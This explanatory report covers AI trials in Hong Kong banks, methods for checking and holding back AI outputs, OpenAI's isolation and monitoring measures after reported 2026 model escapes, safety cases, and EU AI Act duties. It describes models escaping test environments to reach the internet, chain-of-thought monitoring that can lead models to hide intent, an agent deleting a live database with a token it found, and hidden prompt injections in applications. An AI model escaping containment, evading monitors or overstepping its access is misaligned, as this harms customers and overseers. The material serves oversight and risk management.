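The HKMA picked 15 uses from more than 40 proposals, based on their novelty, technical complexity, value to the industry and fair use of the shared computers. Safety was not among the listed criteria, although the banks worked on it during the trials. The banks included HSBC, Citibank and Standard Chartered, and four technology companies worked with them. Among other things, they tested AI that drafts reports on suspicious transactions, assesses small firms' loan applications, detects faked videos and answers customers' questions.

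### How the banks prepared and protected their data

Several banks used public material, such as the product pages on their own websites. Others used internal records and disguised them first, mainly in three ways:

- **Masking** hides personal details. One bank used software that recognises names, identity card numbers and account numbers in running text.
- **Tokenisation**, in the security sense, replaces a detail with a random code. Account ACC-123456 might become TKN-7Z8X9Y, and the bank keeps the key in a separate vault. The model can still learn that two payments came from the same account.
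- **Synthetic data** imitates the patterns in real records without containing any real customer.

Preparing the data often took at least as much effort as fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples of a particular job). The banks typically used 70–80% of their examples for training and held back about 10% for a final test, so that a model could not score well by memorising the answers.

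Synthetic data protects customers best but makes the test easier. Hang Seng Bank used it to test AI for fraud investigations, and the details the model extracted matched the reference answers more than 90% of the time, according to *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*, an August 2026 report in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞). Real case files contain crooked photographs, handwriting and contradictions that nobody thought to include in the synthetic data. The match rate will therefore probably be lower in regular use, and even the rate in the test would leave up to one detail in ten for someone to correct.

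### What the ratings measured

According to the HKMA's report, banks prepared suspicious transaction reports in 30–80% less time, and one kind of memo took about five minutes to process instead of a day. Users rated 86% of the AI's outputs favourably and considered over 70% of its credit assessments valuable as a reference.

The HKMA does not say how many outputs people rated, who chose them or what the rating scale was. The other 14% might have been clumsily worded or contained invented facts. Users also cannot take into account errors they don't notice. An investigator who has not read the whole account history may give a high rating to a draft report that leaves out a suspicious payment. A loan officer may find an assessment useful even though she had to correct the applicant's income. Neither percentage shows how many wrong outputs people accepted, which a bank would need to know to estimate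 the harm.

Automatic scores have a similar weakness. One bank fine-tuned a model on 1,000 annotated examples to draft suspicious transaction reports. The bank tested it with BLEU and ROUGE, which score from 0 to 1 how closely a text's wording matches a version written by a person. Both scores rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86. This shows that the model had learned to write like the bank's experts, but a draft whose only error was naming the wrong account holder would lose almost nothing on either score.

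The banks also tried misleading and contradictory inputs, and some took measures against prompt injection. The report gives no success rates for attacks, so it does not show whether these measures worked.

### How to hold back a single document

The circuit breaker stops a whole process. When a bank handles thousands of documents, it also needs a way to stop one of them while the others continue. The banks tried several parts of such a system, though the HKMA does not describe one bank that combined them all. For a loan application, the complete sequence might look like this:

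1. **Format check.** The model has to return its answer in fixed fields, such as a date and an amount. Ordinary software rejects anything else.
2. **Rule check.** The software tests whether the values make sense. If the bank lends at most 60% of a property's value, an application for HK$800,000 on a HK$1,000,000 flat cannot go through automatically. A Hong Kong identity card number ends in a check digit, which exposes most misread numbers.
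3. **Comparison with the source.** The model quotes the passage from which it took each value, and the software looks for that passage in the document. This catches invented quotations. It does not catch a real figure in the wrong role, such as the amount of an earlier loan.
4. **Confidence threshold.** The model states how sure it is of each value. If the figure is too low, the document goes no further.
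5. **Quarantine queue.** The software holds every document that failed a check where no later system can act on it. It stores the reason with the document and raises an alarm if nobody opens it within, say, a day.
6. **Human review.** An employee reads the original and corrects or confirms the values. For the most important fields, she should enter the value before she sees the model's answer, because otherwise she may simply agree with it.
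7. **Fallback.** If the model fails or the queue grows too long, the bank returns to the process it used before.

The first two checks take almost no time and catch the obvious cases, so running them first leaves people fewer to review. To make the sequence fail closed, the bank should require a recorded pass from every check.

One bank used a model to decide whether a news item or database entry referred to its customer or to someone else with the same name. The model could answer "relevant", "irrelevant" or "not sure", but it often used "not sure" wrongly because its training data contained few ambiguous cases. The bank added an uncertainty threshold that sent uncertain cases to compliance staff, and used their decisions to improve the model. The HKMA does not report how much the accuracy rose.

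Some banks also reduced the number of errors that the checks had to catch. One had its model write placeholders instead of certain product names and values, and ordinary software filled in the correct text from a database. Another instructed its chatbot to quote the title of its source and gave users a button that opened the exact paragraph, though this helps only users who press the button.

Some errors will pass every check, and the customer may be the first to notice. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a graduate student's response to an HKMA discussion paper, gives a hypothetical example in which a bank's agent mistakes a woman's regular fee income for transfers between her own accounts and refuses her a loan. She can spot and correct the mistake because the refusal lists the payments the agent left out, instead of giving only "insufficient income" as the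 reason.

### Two thresholds for 10,000 documents a day

The confidence threshold decides how much work the people get. Suppose a bank processes 10,000 documents a day and the model misreads 312 of them. These invented figures show how the errors are spread:

| Model's stated confidence | Documents | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 6,000 | 12 |
| 95% to under 99% | 2,500 | 50 |
| 80% to under 95% | 1,000 | 100 |
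| Under 80% | 500 | 150 |

The bank could review everything below 95% or everything below 99%. A review takes three minutes.

| | Review below 95% | Review below 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to review | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 10 | 25 |
| Errors that pass without review | 62 | 12 |
| All errors that pass if reviewers miss one in five | 112 | 72 |

The higher threshold adds 2,500 reviews a day, or 125 hours of work, to find at most 50 more errors, which is at least two and a half hours for each error. That is too long to spend catching a misspelt street name but reasonable for a wrong mortgage amount, so the bank should set a separate threshold for each field.

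The last row assumes that reviewers stay equally attentive when the queue is longer. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on. If the longer queue made the bank's reviewers miss 30% of errors instead of 20%, 102 errors would pass. That is only 10 fewer than with the lower threshold, and the bank would be paying 15 more people.

All of this works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. The model in the table is well calibrated, but this isn't guaranteed, because a language model generates a confidence figure in the same way as the rest of its text. An overconfident model might give at least 99% confidence for 9,000 documents but get 180 of them wrong. With the higher threshold, the bank would review only the other 1,000 documents and expect at most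 90 errors among the 9,000 instead of the actual 180.

To calibrate the model, the bank can run it on several thousand old documents whose correct values are known, group the answers by stated confidence and count the errors in each group. If answers in the 99% group are right 98% of the time, the software should treat "99%" as 98%. This correction does not show which answers in the group are wrong. If the model gives 99% for nearly everything, no threshold will separate right answers from wrong ones, and the bank needs another signal, such as whether two separate readings of the document agree.

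The group of documents that looks safest needs the largest sample. If the bank checked 1,500 documents from it and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.2% at 95% confidence, which is the 12 errors a day in the table. Calibration can also become invalid when the bank changes the model or customers start using a new form. People should therefore keep checking a random sample of the documents that pass.

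A confidence figure does not protect against fraud, because text hidden in an application could instruct the model to report a false income with 100% confidence. The rule check and a comparison with the applicant's account history would not depend on the model's confidence.

### One model checks another

Human review is expensive, so the second round of trials was meant to automate more of it. The HKMA (2025) selected 27 uses of AI from 20 banks and 14 technology partners. Under the slogan "A.I. vs. A.I.", some banks tested models that check the quality of another model's output, and others used AI to attack their own fraud defences. Trials began in early 2026 on a dedicated platform at Cyberport, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating A.I. Innovation*.

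A second model can check things that fixed rules cannot, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point of a complaint. Checking is often easier than writing, and the second model can be limited to one narrow question. It also applies the same scrutiny to every document, even across thousands of them.

Two models can make the same mistake. They have often been trained on similar text, and two models from the same supplier may share much of their training. Suppose a checker normally catches 90% of errors. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would miss about 31 of the 312 errors. But suppose half of the 312 come from smudged digits or unusual date formats that both models misread, and the checker misses all of those. Then 156 errors pass, plus about 16 of the others, for a total of 172. The 90% rate would hold only for ordinary errors, so it would mislead the bank about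 how many errors get through.

One experiment from the first round had this weakness. A bank wanted a small model to identify investment opportunities in financial news, and trained it on reasoning written by a large model. A language model then compared successive versions on 500 articles and preferred the last version to the one before in about 70% of cases. The bank also calculated a "hit rate" by comparing the small models' answers with a large model's analysis. The HKMA does not say whether the same large model was used for all three tasks. Either way, the hit rate measures agreement with another model, and a small model that had copied the large one's errors would score well. To test whether the ideas were good, the bank would have needed to compare them with experts' judgements or later market movements.

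A bank can measure the overlap before launch by collecting several hundred errors that its first model really made and counting how many the checker approves. Randomly inserted errors are less useful because they are easier to spot than the plausible ones a model makes. The overlap will probably be smaller if the checker comes from another supplier and receives the original document without the first model's explanation. Claude Code's auto mode withholds explanations for the same reason. Ordinary software should still do the arithmetic and the rule checks, since it fails in different places from a language model. If both models read the same hostile document, a hidden instruction in it can target both.

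### From documents to agents

The second round ended in October 2026. 卢 (2026), in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, a Chinese-language report on the HKMA's new framework for responsible AI, writes that the authority called the results positive and that over 60% of the uses explored agents. *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, an HKMA announcement of 27 August 2026, describes a wider version of the scheme, which the HKMA runs with the regulators for securities, insurance and pensions. They chose 36 uses from nearly 100 proposals, involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners. The trials concentrate on agents that handle whole processes, including payments and insurance claims, and on AI that supervises the actions of other AI. Technical trials were to start later that year.

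Hang Seng is testing an "AI judge" that checks a chatbot's answers before customers see them, which is the right time to check because the bank can still withhold an answer. But the customer is waiting in the chat, so the check must take only seconds, and an answer can't sit in a quarantine queue for a day. The natural fallback is to pass the conversation to an employee.

With agents, the item to hold back is an action instead of a document. The judge therefore also needs either the history of the task, as in Chen and colleagues' Cordon system, or a running total from ordinary software.

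Another trial deals with responsibility for payments made by AI agents. LiveNews.co.nz's *HKT to participate in GenA.I. Sandbox++ to develop AI Agent identity verification* (2026), a reposted company press release, describes a digital identity that ties each payment agent to a verified person or company. A bank could then refuse unknown agents and trace each payment to the person or company responsible. The identity does not prove that they wanted the payment, because a manipulated agent would present the same valid credentials.

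The trials come early enough to influence what most firms do. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨金融學院籲金融及教育界反思人才培訓* reported in November 2026 that 13% of the Hong Kong financial institutions surveyed already used AI agents and another 56% planned to.

### Graduation is not approval

Taking part in such a scheme is also good publicity. When the first round ended, the HKMA's head of banking supervision announced that the participants had "officially graduated" and called them "esteemed alumni" (Chu, 2025, *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium*). A customer who hears this could easily conclude that the HKMA had examined the products and found them safe.

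Banks have an interest in leaving that impression. On the day the HKMA announced the results of the second round, Ping An Digital Bank issued a press release about its system for recognising faked faces, reposted as LiveNews.co.nz's *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026). It reported a detection accuracy of over 96% in the sandbox tests. Whether that is good depends on the mix of real and faked faces and on which errors the system made. Suppose 20 of 10,000 selfies are fakes. A system that misjudges 4% of each kind would catch about 19 fakes and wrongly flag 399 honest customers. A system that accepted every selfie would be 99.8% accurate but catch no fakes.

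The HKMA does not certify anything, and its report includes a note that the banks' summaries do not necessarily represent its views. Taking part does not reduce a bank's liability either. According to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026), Raymond Chan, who heads the authority's enforcement work, said the HKMA would never accept the excuse that a machine had caused a failure of internal controls. Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* reported that Hong Kong's financial secretary took the same position in November, saying that agents can carry out tasks but the institution remains responsible.

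These statements reach banks more readily than customers, so there is still a risk of a misleading impression, but it does not outweigh the value of the scheme. Without the sandbox, the banks would probably have run the same experiments on their own, and the supervisor would have learned about problems later. Banks that did not take part can also learn from the published methods. The HKMA could make the scheme more informative by publishing the error rates for each use, including the cases that reviewers missed, and any projects that banks gave up. Its 2025 report names failed intermediate attempts but no use that failed altogether.

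If a supplier offered the insurer a claims agent that had "completed" the Hong Kong sandbox, the insurer should ask which version was tested, whether the documents were real, how many errors got through and who counted them. The insurer would still have to calibrate the agent's confidence on its own customers' claims, because a confidence threshold that works for typed bank forms may fail on photographs of crumpled receipts.

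## Isolating models before release: OpenAI's changes after the July 2026 incident

The Hong Kong banks kept their trials on a separate platform, which protects customers only as long as the separation holds. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got out of an environment that was meant to have no internet access and reached another company's systems. Anthropic traced four incidents of its own to test environments that were wrongly connected to the internet. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

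OpenAI has since rebuilt the environment where it trains and tests its most capable models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (post, 18 August 2026) explains the first changes, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) explains the resulting system.

### Four pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times while it made these changes:

- **July:** Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most capable models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then checked each kind of job before letting it resume.
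- **7 August:** It could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- **18 August:** It announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.
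- **20 September to 1 October:** An agent in training reached an outside service despite the new restrictions. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

The September pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and had itself attacked the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued for this approach in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, saying that a laboratory should wait until it meets a safety standard instead of for a fixed period. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down as long as its own safeguards held.

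### Training without a live internet

Models in training now have no connection to the live internet. For web-search tasks, OpenAI had already been using a stored copy of the web, which lets a model practise searching without contacting a real website. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November post, describes three barriers around each job: a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary that cuts the cluster of computers off from the internet.

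OpenAI designed the network controls so that a break-in at one job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. It also requires stronger sandboxes for software that only processes a model's output, because a harmful output could take over the program that reads it. One example at the insurer is the program that turns its component's replies into PDF letters.

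The barriers are strict at this stage because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, to prevent harm by itself. A model in training has not completed its safety training, and people cannot review every action it takes. Research projects can also run at a much larger scale than ordinary use. In one, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem.

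OpenAI keeps testing the barriers by having teams of its strongest models look for a way out. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI did this before resuming training. The September escape shows why the tests have to continue, since it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its network isolation. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers, so that one wrong setting would no longer be enough to allow an escape.

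### How a job stops within 35 seconds

An automatic monitor noticed the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job nevertheless ran on, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, contrasted the delay with lawmakers' calls for AI kill switches. In November OpenAI introduced a central stop for its research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the procedure:

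1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or orders a pause.
2. The order goes to Control Room with the job's identification number.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.
4. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of asking Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

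The stop works at the point where every job has to request output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into a program. It also fails closed, meaning that if Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more output. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt all of OpenAI's research on its most capable models, which is easier to accept than halting a service that customers are using.

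The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate, so a faster switch would have helped only if someone had used it sooner. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

A lot of data can leak even in 35 seconds. If each of the insurer's 500,000 customer records takes up 2 kilobytes, the whole database is one gigabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 megabytes a second, 175,000 records could leave in 35 seconds and all of them in 100 seconds. Stopping the system is more useful against harm that builds up slowly. For customer data, the insurer needs a barrier that keeps the data from leaving and a trial database with few real records.

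### What the monitoring costs

Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models need to produce their output. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown. OpenAI says it will not pass the cost on to customers.

The money pays for monitoring in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the reasoning, the tool actions and the job as a whole. If they find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Under the August rules, those teams should pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September, however, the stop took much longer than 30 minutes.

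The monitors also depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's earlier research found that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. OpenAI now tests how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before release.

### From research to staff use to release

A model has to pass a safety review before each move to a wider group of users. The review covers the model and the safeguards around it, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak.

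| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, staff chats, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI says the risk changes in a major way when staff start using a model, because the model leaves the isolated environment and can affect the company's own systems. Before then, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model would behave. Before release, it adds more safety tests and automated attacks, and has outsiders test the most capable models.

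Staff use can reveal problems that earlier tests miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when a limited group of employees used it. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. The insurer could add the same intermediate stage by having claims handlers use the component's drafts for a month before any customer receives one.

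OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to judge its evidence generously. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

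### What a safety case is

The reviewers need something to review. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has three parts:

- The claim states what is safe, where and under which conditions.
- The argument explains why the claim follows from a set of smaller statements.
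- The evidence consists of test results, records and inspections that support each statement.

A list of working controls is not enough. Knight Capital's compliance department had one, but nobody had used it to argue that a faulty program could not flood the market. A safety case makes that missing step visible because readers can ask what would happen if any of its statements were false.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. It treats full safety cases as a goal and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

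The September escape tested an early safety case. According to IANS, OpenAI said the case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Because the case did not rely on the barrier alone, OpenAI learned of the failure within minutes and knew which assumption to correct.

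### A safety case for the insurer's trial

Suppose the insurer wants to try its claims component for four weeks on copies of 200 real claims. Another company hosts the model, so some data has to leave the insurer's machines, and a claim that "no data leaves" would be false from the start. A more exact version is:

*During the trial, the component cannot send customer data to anyone except the model's supplier, under the insurer's own account.*

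The argument is that the insurer has closed the three routes by which data could get out: the network, the component's tools and any other system that the trial machine can log in to. If one turns out to be open, staff can stop the component quickly.

| Statement | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The network rules permit only the supplier's address and the insurer's account there | Configuration check: someone who did not write the rules reads them on the running machine | Any other permitted destination or account |
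| The rules work | 40 connection attempts from inside, by different methods, to an outside server that the insurer controls | A single attempt that gets through |
| The tools cannot carry data out | A test letter and a test payment | Either one leaves the trial folder |
| Nothing on the machine opens a live system | A search for stored passwords and keys, and a login attempt with each | A single successful login |
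| Staff can stop the component | A rehearsed stop at a moment the operators don't expect | Output or tool calls after one minute, or a job that restarts itself |

The configuration check also has to cover the supplier's settings. If the hosted model can search the web from the supplier's machines, it could send out a customer's name in a search term, and the insurer's network rules would not apply.

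The connection attempts must run on the trial machine under the component's own account, since different rules may apply to an administrator's laptop. The insurer should check the outside server's log as well as the error messages on the trial machine, because a request can deliver data even if no answer comes back. The insurer also needs one attempt that should succeed, to the supplier's permitted address, because otherwise 40 failures might mean only that the test program was broken.

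For the rehearsal, an employee stops the component in the middle of a batch and measures how long it continues to act. She should also check for programs the model has already started, since blocking its output may not end them. She should then repeat the rehearsal with the stop system switched off to find out whether the component halts or carries on.

All of this would probably take two people a few days, and the connection attempts can afterwards run automatically every night. The safety case expires when somebody changes the network, the tools or the model. It leaves out some risks, such as a leak at the supplier or an employee who photographs the screen, and it should list them so that nobody assumes they are covered. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support outside experts who can review such documents. At the insurer, an auditor or a colleague from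 another department could try to disprove each line.

### When a test environment is part of production

A test environment with live credentials is part of production. At PocketOS, the agent was working on a test system when it found the token it used to delete the live database. If test and live systems share a login service, log server or file store, a program that takes over that service from the test side may also reach the live side. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced its systems' permanent permissions.

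The insurer can list every system that the trial machine can log in to or write to, then mark those that live systems also use. It should either give the trial its own copy of each marked system or protect the trial as strictly as the live systems. The list should also include environments run by suppliers. Meta attributed an incident with one of its models to a misconfiguration by an outside testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

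### What only a large laboratory can afford

An ordinary company cannot adopt some of OpenAI's measures. The insurer cannot run classifiers on the internal activity of a model that somebody else hosts. It also cannot have teams of the strongest models attack its own barriers for weeks, keep a stored copy of the web, have safety researchers on call at all hours or give four outside organisations a place to work. OpenAI itself reports that the new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

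The insurer needs less than OpenAI because it doesn't train models and its component has only a few tools. It can block outgoing connections with the firewall it already owns. A second model that reads the component's tool calls might add about 20% to the model's cost, as OpenAI's monitoring does, so a trial that spends €2,000 on the model would spend another €400. Instead of Control Room, the insurer can route every request to the model through one small program that can refuse them all if the component has to be stopped. Cancelling the insurer's access key at the supplier would also stop the component, but the supplier's systems may store permissions for a while too, so the insurer should also time how long the cancellation takes to work.

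## What official guidance and EU law ask for before launch

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Companies that use AI can also consult official guidance, and from December 2027 the EU AI Act will impose binding duties on some of them. Both the guidance and the Act call for testing before launch, but neither specifies how many tests without a failure are enough.

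### Advice from six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It includes a hypothetical case similar to the insurer's. A company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers, gives it broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm, because the logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent.

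To limit such damage through isolation, the agencies recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains, giving each agent its own identity, and checking its permission at every request instead of only once at start-up. At the insurer, the agent that reads claims and one that refunds premiums would run under different accounts on separate parts of the network.

Agents should also have no write access to logs. In another of the agencies' examples, someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. At the insurer, the software that carries out tool calls should therefore write the log under its own account. Each entry should record which e-mail the component had read, so that staff can see whose text prompted a payment.

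By default, an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person, but an overconfident agent will not stop. The agencies also advise that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve an action. The insurer can follow both recommendations by listing doubtful cases in advance, such as a missing invoice or two customers with the same name, and having ordinary software stop those claims.

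The guidance also calls for a way to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. Rolling back the agent does not repair data it has already changed, so the insurer also needs its change log and backups. An ill-prepared rollback can make a failure worse, as it did at Knight Capital. The insurer should save the model version, standing instructions, tools and permissions as one set, because restoring only some of them could create an untested combination.

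Finally, the agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and autonomy in steps. Operators keep evaluating the agent and remove some of its access if it fails.

### Low-risk tasks only?

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process. Taken literally, the limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out the insurer's component, which reads bank details and proposes payments, and probably many of the claims agents that insurers already run.

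One argument for wider use is that the risk of a task depends on the limits around the agent as well as on the task itself. A component that can pay out at most €60,000 a day is less dangerous than one without a cap, even if both make the same mistakes. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it gives capable agents more freedom inside a sandbox. Some of the agencies' own advice also supports this argument. They ask companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before an agent deletes critical records, which would hardly be necessary if agents were confined to low-risk tasks.

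This argument is convincing for money but much weaker for confidential data. The insurer can calculate its largest possible loss from payments and decide whether it can afford that loss. With medical reports, it can limit how many customers a leak would affect, but not how badly the leak would hurt each of them. A limit also works only if the barrier enforcing it holds, as OpenAI's July incident showed.

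The insurer could reasonably be less cautious than the agencies advise for spoiled-food claims and follow their advice for injury claims. The agencies advise putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a few practices. Among the systems it allows, those classed as high-risk carry the heaviest duties, and they fall into two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The second covers AI that serves as a safety component in products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

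The duties for Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows such a standard can presume it meets the corresponding duty. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

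Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has one developed) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. In-house use counts as putting a system into service, so an insurer that builds a high-risk system for its own staff is also a provider.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the provider still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test the system before it goes on the market or into service | Which error rate is acceptable |
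| 14 | Enable people to override the system and stop it | How fast the stop must work, and what state is safe |
| 15 | Make the system resilient to faults and manipulation | Whether it needs a backup or fail-safe plan |

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a provider must set the passing mark before running the tests. The provider must also remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and use further controls for the risks that remain. This is close to Anthropic's advice to design the confinement before the model's behaviour. The provider must also give users information and, where appropriate, training.

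Under Article 14, people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and bring the system to "a halt in a safe state". For a system that assesses loan applications, a safe state might mean that it stops making decisions and staff take over the queue. The provider must also help the people in charge stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the testers in Anthropic's coding study refused few dangerous commands.

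Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", can achieve this, so a fail-safe plan is optional. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs. This probably covers prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. It is unclear how much resilience is enough against prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Under the 2026 amendments, a system that fulfils certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

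A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. A company that buys a high-risk system in 2028 should therefore ask whether the system meets the duties or is exempt under this grace period. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

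### Supervised trials and tests on real people

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. A provider and the authority agree on a plan, and the provider can then develop and test its system for a limited time before launch. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, participants remain liable for damage to others, but authorities do not fine them if they keep to the plan and follow official guidance in good faith. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports a World Bank warning, based on financial technology sandboxes, that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

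*Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the conditions for testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions outside such a sandbox. The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority and, in most cases, register the test. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it gives notice and explains why. As a rule, the people affected must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

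That last condition matters most for containing damage. It would be hard to meet in a test that pays out money or sends letters, but easy in one where staff make the real decision.

### Systems outside these duties

Most systems in a typical company are not high-risk. Articles 9, 14 and 15 normally do not apply to sorting mail, searching documents, writing code or drafting ordinary letters. They also do not apply to the insurer's component as long as it handles claims for spoiled food, because Annex III's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

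A small change in use can bring a system into the high-risk category. If the insurer used the component's records to evaluate its claims handlers' performance, that use would fall under the employment category. If a manager had a general office assistant rank job applicants, the company could itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's supplier would then have to hand over documentation and explain known weaknesses, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Companies should therefore check their suppliers' terms before staff find new uses for a tool.

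A use on the Annex III list can also be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment before launch and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

Other law still applies to systems outside the high-risk class, including the GDPR and its impact assessments and, for trading firms, the rules on trading algorithms. Under the AI Act, every company that uses AI must also support its staff's understanding of it, though the 2026 amendments clarify that no particular level of understanding is mandatory.

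A company can use the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI as a checklist. The code was published in January 2025 and has 13 principles. It asks companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, keep development in separate environments, run security tests before release and be able to restore a known good state. It also recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again.

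### Four stages for the insurer

Suppose the insurer adopts phased deployment voluntarily. It defines a serious error as a payment to the wrong person, an amount wrong by more than €50, or the disclosure of another customer's data.

| Stage | What the component can access | Test before entering the stage | Ground for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented data | Made-up claims and customers; no live systems | Every isolation test in the safety case passes | Any connection or login that should fail succeeds |
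| 2. Live data, outputs unused | Read-only copies of new claims; no mail or payment tools | No serious error in 300 invented claims, and no planted instruction triggers a forbidden tool call | Customer data turns up outside the trial environment |
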